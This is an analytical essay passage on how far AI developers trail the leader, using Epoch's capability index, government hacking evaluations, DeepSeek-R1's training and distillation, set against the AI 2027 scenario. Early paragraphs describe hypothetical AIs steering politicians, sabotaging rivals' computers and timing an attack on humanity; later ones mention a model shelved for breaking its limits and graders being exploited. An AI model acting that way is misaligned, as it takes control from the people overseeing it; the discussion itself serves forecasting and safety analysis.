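In *AI 2027*, robots and factories also multiply much more slowly than ideas do. The robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and somewhat faster with trade. If two such economies double every year and one starts six months after the other, the first is always about 1.4 times as large, or about 1.2 times with a three-month lag. That advantage matters in a war, but it is much smaller than a lead of 25 years of research. If robots doubled every three months instead, a six-month lead would mean having four times as many.

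But the rival has to still be around in June 2028, and the leader could prevent that without robots. By early 2028 Agent-5 is advising politicians and has the military's trust. It could recommend a merger, or a safety rule that only OpenBrain can meet. It could also attack the rival's computers. In August 2027, officials in the scenario are already wondering whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenceless.

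The two and a half years aren't guaranteed either. The AIs can take that long because nobody is about to overtake or expose them. Lifland told AXRP that they are in no rush and want to be sure they could survive without people. If a trustworthy superintelligence were due in six months, waiting would be much more dangerous for them, and they might prefer to attack now. People would be less prepared, but the attack would also be more likely to fail.

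I think the disagreement is more about what happens to the follower during the lag than about how many months the lag lasts. If law and politics keep the follower independent, and it has chips and permission to build, Davidson seems right that it could do a good deal of physical defence from six months behind. In a contest of hacking or persuasion at the speeds of late 2027, being three months behind may be hardly better than being six months behind.

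### How strong the feedback loop is so far

All of this depends on AI speeding up AI research by a factor of ten or more, which nobody has seen yet. Anthropic keeps an index of how far AI has automated the company's research, and reported in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of pace. This is consistent with the scenario, in which the speedup is 1.5x in early 2026 and only reaches about 2x around the end of the year. The larger speedups come later, when AI can do all the coding and then all the research.

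AI Futures Project has become more cautious about the early part of its scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the model behind the original forecasts, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it predicts a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also added a disclaimer to their takeoff forecast that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

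While the speedup is no more than 2, a company three months behind lacks at most six months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and one six months behind lacks at most a year. Companies have closed gaps of that size before. A delay of three to five years would give governments and defenders more time to prepare, but it wouldn't by itself shorten anyone's lag. A company still six months behind when AI takes over the research would be at the same disadvantage in 2031 as in 2027.

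## How far behind the leader the others are

Several organisations have measured how far real AI developers lag behind the leader. Their results for 2026 range from under two months to about eight months, depending on which developers they count as followers and which test they use.

### Measuring a lag

The basic way to measure the gap is to take a follower's score today and find when the leader first scored that high. This only works if the test is neither too easy nor too hard for either model, which is rarely true of a single test. The school maths problems that were hard for the models of 2023 are trivial now, and every model of 2023 would have scored close to zero on the hardest tests of 2026.

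Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining more than fifty tests, or benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index treats each model as having one general level of capability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The score it expects a model to get on a benchmark is

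1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and a together from every score it has, so it can compare an old model with a new one even when no single benchmark is informative about both.

The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a model that scored five points higher could typically handle tasks about twice as long, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that defines a task's length as the time it takes people.

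For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that score, on 5 March, so Kimi K3's time lag was a little over four months. Its capability gap was the roughly five points between its score and that of the leader on its release day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### The companies at the front

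OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Counting every change of leading model can make the race look more open than it is, because the count includes times when a company overtook its own model. On Epoch AI's list of leading models, OpenAI was in front for all but about six weeks from September 2024 to June 2026. Google led for about three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 and for about three more with Gemini 3 Pro that November. OpenAI's three unbroken periods in the lead each lasted between six and seven months, and the last ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

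Models also replace each other faster when companies release them more often. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first years of large language models. Some changes of leader involve score gaps too small to be sure of. In the June edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. After Epoch AI refitted the index with new results, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7.

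OpenAI led for a long time, but only by a small margin. When it released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, Anthropic's best model in the index was Claude Opus 4.7, which had come out a week earlier and was roughly as good as the model OpenAI had released ten weeks before Opus 4.7. Seven weeks later, Anthropic had caught up.

The other companies were further back. This table applies the same method to the index as of 2 August 2026, using each developer's best released model.

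| Developer | Best model | ECI | When another company first scored as high | Lag on 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Nobody had | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | June 2026 | Under 2 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | March 2026 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | March 2026 | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | December 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
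| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | December 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | December 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | December 2025 | Nearly 8 months |

Most of these scores could be off by two or three points either way, so the order of the bottom four means little. But the leader and a Chinese company with an open-weight model were clearly ahead of the rest, including Google, Meta and xAI. Buterin's argument requires only one close follower, and on these figures the leader had exactly one. If those two companies merged, or if their AIs shared a flaw, the next best AI would be about five months behind.

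OpenAI regained the lead in September with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167. That is four or five points above Fable 5, or about four months of progress at the index's usual pace.

### Open-weight models

Buterin also wants people outside the big companies to have strong AI, so the lag of open-weight models also matters. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged about three months since January 2023, with a gap of 7 points. The lag has varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about fourteen months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, widened the gap again that September, and DeepSeek-R1 narrowed it in January 2025.

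For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The lag may have widened slightly, but the 90% interval around the earlier figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI had since changed its method.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap seem inconsistent. The best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, so a four-month lag should mean a gap of about 5 points, and making up 8 points should take more than six months. The mismatch comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts the open model as level with an older leader if the open model wins in at least 5% of these runs, so a model that is probably a little worse can count as having caught up. The gap in points includes no such allowance. If the open model's score has to be strictly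 higher than the older leader's, the average lag grows to six months, or about 7 points at the usual pace. That is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap, so six months is the better figure to compare with the 8 points.

An 8-point gap would mean the closed leader can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open model can, by the rule of thumb from the index's launch.

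Hacking matters more to this argument than most abilities, because Buterin's defenders have to keep the leader out of their computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from ones for people with a technical background but little security experience to ones for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and this held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

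The second kind of test was a complete attack on a simulated network. The network that AISI described in most detail has about twenty machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in hacking even when it was released.

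AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025. But two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had just shown some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those gains as quickly.

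The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender who has to check a lot of ordinary software might reasonably prefer seventy runs of the weaker DeepSeek model to one run of a Claude model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar figures in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 scored as well on an index of hacking benchmarks in October 2026 as the leading closed models had 6 to 7 months before. Open models were also about seven months behind at working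 out how to assemble furniture from photographs.

### Why the figures differ

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it only weeks behind. CAISI could check this with PortBench, its unpublished software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs to fix, where they scored 75% and 81%.

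As Cloutier and colleagues explain, a developer can train for a public benchmark by building many practice exercises that closely resemble the test. This isn't outright cheating, and it raises the score, but the model may not improve much at other work. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively than their closed competitors, so its index may understate how far behind open models are.

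How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the choice of test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's wider set of hacking tests put the same model half a year behind the leaders. This difference doesn't prove that Z.ai trained for CyberGym, because a model can be better at finding known flaws than at the rest of hacking.

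Some public tests also show small gaps because every model scores close to full marks. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored 95% or more on its three sets of school competition maths. Harder public tests can still show larger gaps. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 got 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 got 41% and Mythos Preview got 57%.

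Differences between models are larger on long tasks than on short ones, which may be why AISI found a larger lag on its simulated networks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%. If a task has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first model finishes 72% of the time and the second 19%. A mistake is less likely to ruin a real attack, because the model can go back and try again. AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

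The measured lag also depends on which closed model an open one has to match. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and time how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. They find that this time has halved with every era. It was 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models. In the current era, in which models carry out long jobs on a computer, one open model passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and another passed GPT-5.2 in six. But by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, several better closed models were already out. Open models can therefore match older closed models faster each time without getting any closer to the current leader.

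Their benchmarks put Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, though they prefer Fable for daily work. The longer lags, of six months or more, are probably the better guide for Buterin's argument, because guarding a country's networks is a long task and no developer can practise on a published copy of the attack.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can use. OpenBrain keeps the dangerous models in *AI 2027* to itself, and the figures could be badly wrong for those models.

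If a leader waits longer than its followers between finishing a model and releasing it, the true lag is longer than the measured one:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

The delay between finishing a model's training and releasing it can be as long as the measured lag between developers. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before the public got Claude Fable 5. If the measured lag is four months and the follower releases its model one month after training, a 114-day delay by the leader makes the true lag nearly seven months. Followers sometimes delay releases too. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished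 safety work.

The index would have been misleading in the AI 2027 scenario. In June 2027, a comparison of released models could easily have shown OpenBrain's competitors level with it or ahead, while its real lead was growing. A highly specialised model can also score low on the ECI despite excelling in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and OpenBrain specialises in AI research.

Outsiders can't always test a company's best model, as two cases from the autumn of 2026 show. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths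 papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

Mathematicians can judge some of what that model can do from the manuscripts, but the manuscripts don't place it on a common scale or show whether Anthropic or Google has an equally good internal model. OpenAI might be months further ahead than the index suggests, or all three companies might be holding back similar models. Finding out would require testing their internal models on the same benchmarks at the same time.

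### Whether one lab is pulling away

Among released models, no company has a lead like the one AI 2027 gives OpenBrain in late 2027. GPT-4 led for a year, but since then no company has stayed in front for much more than seven months, and OpenAI's closest rival in the spring of 2026 was about ten weeks behind. So Buterin's first condition, that at least one follower reaches each level soon after the leader, has held so far.

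But the figures fit *AI 2027* just as well. In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are 3–9 months behind at the end of 2025, and most real followers have been within that range. OpenBrain's lead grows only when progress speeds up.

The public record contains little evidence of how far behind the others would be if progress sped up, because progress has been so regular. The best score on Epoch AI's measure has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. If overall progress became five times as fast, as it does by June 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, a four-month lag would be a gap of about 23 points, roughly the difference between o1, released in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra.

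The only speedup to learn from came around April 2024, when the best score went from rising about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight developers fell further behind for a while when reasoning models appeared, but they have stayed within months of the leading models. However, the pace only about doubled, and the leading companies kept selling their new models, so followers could use them and study their output. No real follower has yet had to keep up with a leader that speeds up far more than that and keeps its best models to itself.

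## DeepSeek-R1 and how followers catch up

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and a paper explaining the method. The episode is a partial test of whether a company can keep a new kind of AI to itself, since no real leader has yet been as secretive or as fast as OpenBrain.

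### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in less than two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it costs much less to train and run than its size suggests.

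DeepSeek then trained this base model on maths, programming and logic problems with answers that a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure, a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. The program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek didn't use another neural network to grade these answers, because in long training runs a model learns to exploit its grader's mistakes.

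The 16 answers are then compared with each other. If an answer earns reward r, its advantage A is

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at each step. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to almost 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as big as the first, to predict how well each answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary.

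But if all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the base model has to solve hard problems at least occasionally. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) concludes that having a good, cheap base model like V3 was most of the difficulty.

This first stage produced R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while the average human competitor scores about 38%. DeepSeek showed it no worked examples at this stage, yet it began to write much longer answers and recheck its own steps. The word "wait" was almost absent from its reasoning at first and became common after about 8,000 training steps. But V3's training data already included a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web, so R1-Zero didn't have to develop this kind of reasoning from scratch.

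R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model wasn't much good at anything except reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 good reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, and trained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning covered reasoning and general helpfulness.

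DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. In this process, called distillation, the small models learned from R1's answers and did no reinforcement learning themselves. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. Even one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, three times as much as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model from the previous spring. But it scored only 34% on graduate-level science questions, well below GPT-4o's 50%, so distillation had passed on a skill without much of the related knowledge.

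### Scores and costs

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, compares R1 with the full version of o1 from December 2024, using OpenAI's own scores for o1.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
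| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Epoch AI counted 11 results that DeepSeek gave for both R1 and o1, and o1 won six of them. Epoch thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since companies tend to publish comparisons that make their own models look good.

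DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *Nature* supplement puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. The total is just under $5.9 million.

These figures cover only the final training runs. The V3 report says it leaves out earlier research and test runs, and the R1 figure leaves out earlier experiments on a smaller model. Neither figure includes salaries or the price of the chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open American model, reports how many days training took instead of a single price, because a price like V3's leaves out much of the work. One stage needed about 18 hours of computing per run but took several days because the machines were unstable.

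In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost around $1 billion. He couldn't confirm the reports, and he runs a competitor. But if they are even roughly right, DeepSeek's chips cost more than 150 times as much as the training runs in its papers. R1 shows that a company can copy a new method cheaply if it already has a lot of chips and experience, but not that $6 million alone is enough.

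### How long it took

The time DeepSeek needed to catch up depends on which OpenAI model starts the clock and what counts as catching up.

| From | To | Time | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months | DeepSeek had a working reasoning model |
| Full o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | About a month | R1 had similar scores on the tests DeepSeek reported |
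| Full o1, December 2024 | R1 update, May 2025 | About 5 months | The update had drawn level on the ECI |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1 update, May 2025 | 8.5 months | The update had drawn level on a set of hard reasoning tests |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months | No open model had drawn level on a set of unusual programming tasks |

The one-month figure is the least informative. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out in a note to *AI 2027* that OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, and so had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. Secret work can also make the real gap shorter than release dates suggest. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though Anthropic released nothing at the time.

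The 8.5-month figure comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who found R1 about 12 points behind at first, on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. The last row comes from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses WeirdML, a test in which models write code for strange machine-learning problems. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model in that comparison, but neither R1 nor its May update matched o1.

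Other estimates are based on V3 rather than R1, because the base model was the harder part. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind. Amodei thought V3 came close to American models that were 7–10 months older.

If other companies have a new method within four months, no company can expect to be the only one with that kind of AI for long, which supports Buterin's argument. But if they need 8.5 months or more to match the first version, the leader has time to build the next one. OpenAI, for example, released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025, a month before DeepSeek's update. At the tenfold speed that OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, the 4.5-month difference between these lags would amount to nearly four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

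All of these figures are also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. Someone defending against today's leader needs to know the second. The two are the same only if the follower goes on to progress as fast as the leader did, and we can't tell from R1 whether a follower would do that during an intelligence explosion.

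### Copying methods and hiring people

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with little computing power could stay near the front. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. A shortcut closes such a gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. DeepSeek's inventions, such as group-relative scoring, don't clearly give poorer companies that advantage, because DeepSeek published them and its richer rivals can use them too. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said R1 had been "quite influential".

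Copying the leader works even when the leader publishes little. Once people know something is possible, they put in effort they wouldn't have risked before. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a rival within seven months, using about half the computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. The rival scored 80, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

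DeepSeek got a similar hint from o1, a model anyone could use. OpenBrain gives its rivals no such hint when it keeps Agent-2 in-house. They might still guess from its behaviour, or hear rumours, that AI was doing most of its research, and that might be enough to point them in the right direction. But Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. At the scenario's August 2027 pace, the leader would use those months to make as much algorithmic progress as would ordinarily take over six years.

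Followers can also learn from each other. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that Chinese companies deliberately build on one another's published work, whereas in Silicon Valley technical secrets spread when employees chat with friends at other companies. The Chinese companies could keep doing this even if the leader published nothing. It would help them stay level with each other, but they would have to find the leader's latest ideas for themselves.

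Hiring also spreads ideas between companies, usually to the leader's advantage. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Researchers move in both directions between the leading companies and smaller ones.

In the scenario, only 50 officials and about 200 OpenBrain researchers know what Agent-2 can do. A rival that hired one of those researchers in early 2027 would learn a great deal. By September it might learn much less, because what a researcher knew a month earlier would be badly out of date, and perhaps nobody at OpenBrain would understand the AIs' newest ideas well enough to explain them.

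### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's model without knowing how the leader made it. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities the leader's model gives to every possible next token, which outsiders usually can't see. But training on answers alone works well enough, as the small models trained on R1's answers show.

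Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. If each was about 10,000 tokens long, as Lambert suggests, they would total about 100 billion tokens, roughly 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into its small models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has also alleged that somebody prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked.

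Similar suspicions had followed R1. DeepSeek replied in the *Nature* supplement that V3 learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it didn't add any on purpose in the final phase of V3's basic training. This may well be true, but it is hard to check from outside. The reply also doesn't cover Claude or the models DeepSeek has built since. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of the words the models tend to use, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to Google's, but doesn't treat it as strong evidence. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

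Whoever is right, distillation probably helps. The model in *Olmo 3* beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, and its training included distillation. Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed there. The savings can be far larger on a single benchmark, but Epoch AI guesses that, over a broad range of work, distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

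Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because more of a model's ability now comes from its own trial and error. On this view, a follower can start by training on the leader's answers but still has to build its own practice problems and pay for its own reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did.

A secretive leader can also stop selling its best model, or sell it but hide its reasoning steps. OpenAI did the latter with o1, showing users only the final answer and keeping the most useful training material from them. DeepSeek-R1 then showed that 800,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a good reasoner, so other companies now know how useful those hidden steps are for training.

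In *AI 2027*, rivals get one more chance at distillation in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. Agent-3-mini is itself distilled from Agent-3, so rivals would be distilling a model that had already lost some of Agent-3's ability. By the time they finished, OpenBrain would probably have Agent-4. A model distilled from a misaligned one may also pick up some of its traits.

### Cheaper training and chips

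Even without copying anyone, a follower can wait for training to become cheaper. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling to about a quarter each year, and he argued that V3 roughly fit this trend. A model as good as the American ones should cost a quarter to a third as much to train a year later. If V3 was somewhat worse, so that it needed only half that amount, a cost of about an eighth of the American models' would have been normal.

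Other comparisons make V3 look more impressive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which did no better on tests despite using 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, about eleven times as many as V3. But Llama may not have been especially efficient, and Amodei had more recent models in mind.

His guess makes it possible to estimate how much of the catching up falling costs can explain. If costs fall by a factor of four each year, they take about 20 months to fall by a factor of ten, so a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power that relied on falling costs alone would be about 20 months behind. The leading Chinese companies were only about five to eight months behind in August 2026. If distillation reduced the computing power they needed by a factor of five, they would only have to wait six months for costs to halve. This estimate is very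 rough, because both numbers are guesses and companies put different shares of their chips into training. But it suggests that distillation, or something else that depends on the leader's openness, could account for much of the difference.

During an intelligence explosion, the effect of falling training costs would depend on who knew the new methods. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and everyone could use them, the 20-month wait would shrink to two months. If the leader kept its discoveries secret, followers could lower their training costs only through their own research, with weaker AI researchers than the leader's.

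Chips are different because a follower keeps the ones it already owns when the leader stops sharing its work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which American rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. Its chief executive has said that the company's problem was the chip bans and never money. American companies are now building datacentres that will hold millions of chips. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap in the next two or three years, though smuggling, renting chips abroad and domestic production all help it.

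But a follower also needs to know what to do with its chips. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies have far more computing power than OpenBrain and still fall behind. Chips would let a follower act quickly on a leaked idea or run many copies of a weaker model in defence, but it may not be able to do more than that if the leader is very secretive.

### Chinese open models since R1

R1 changed which companies published their weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. In 2024 the open models people talked about were mostly Meta's, and by early 2026 Lambert found that they all came from China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the Chinese interest in open models back to late 2022. The United States restricted chip exports that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.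 Open-weight models soon became central to Chinese companies' efforts to catch up with fewer resources.

The newer models are also more useful than R1. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and office jobs that companies pay Anthropic to do. By August 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash was about three months further behind the leader than Moonshot's Kimi K3. China has had a close follower ever since R1, but it hasn't always been the same company, so a defender that had built its plans around DeepSeek would have had to switch.

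Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea that the gap between Chinese and American models is about to disappear. In May 2026, Amodei said China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on important benchmarks. One executive told NDTV that catching up used to take ten months and now takes four, and that soon there would be no gap.

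That seems premature. Amodei was talking about hacking, and the benchmarks Kimi K3 did so well on mainly tested other things. In Epoch AI's comparison of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 was still 6–7 months behind, at the lower end of Amodei's range. Lambert had written in February that the overall gap was holding steady at about six months, and that every few months a new open model set off the same excitement. Even Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

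Chinese companies are not committed to publishing everything either. Since mid-2024 Alibaba has released most of its models openly but kept its best ones closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed at first and perhaps open it later. A company that is behind gains attention and users by giving its model away, but it has less reason to do so once customers will pay for it.

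Governments can change this as well, and *AI 2027* describes one way China might. In the scenario, Chinese companies share their ideas from mid-2026, and later their weights, but only with one another inside a national project. The companies would benefit from each other's work, but people elsewhere who relied on Chinese open models for their defence would stop getting new ones.

### What R1 shows about a single leader

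R1 is good evidence against a lasting American monopoly on any one method. Within months, DeepSeek had a model comparable to o1, despite working with restricted chips and almost no official information about o1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even very effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target.

R1 is weaker evidence that a follower can take the lead. Amodei considers it much less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeats what OpenAI had already done. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objects that he passes over R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests considered more important than R1. The objection has some merit, since DeepSeek showed that simple rewards could produce good reasoning without worked examples and let everyone see how. But OpenAI may have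 known this already, and even if DeepSeek's method was original, OpenAI built a reasoning model first.

Amodei thinks chips will decide who leads in AI. He called early 2025 a "crossover point" when several companies could do reasoning training well, because it was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions. He thought AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, America and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a time, and might use it to build better AI and make their lead last.

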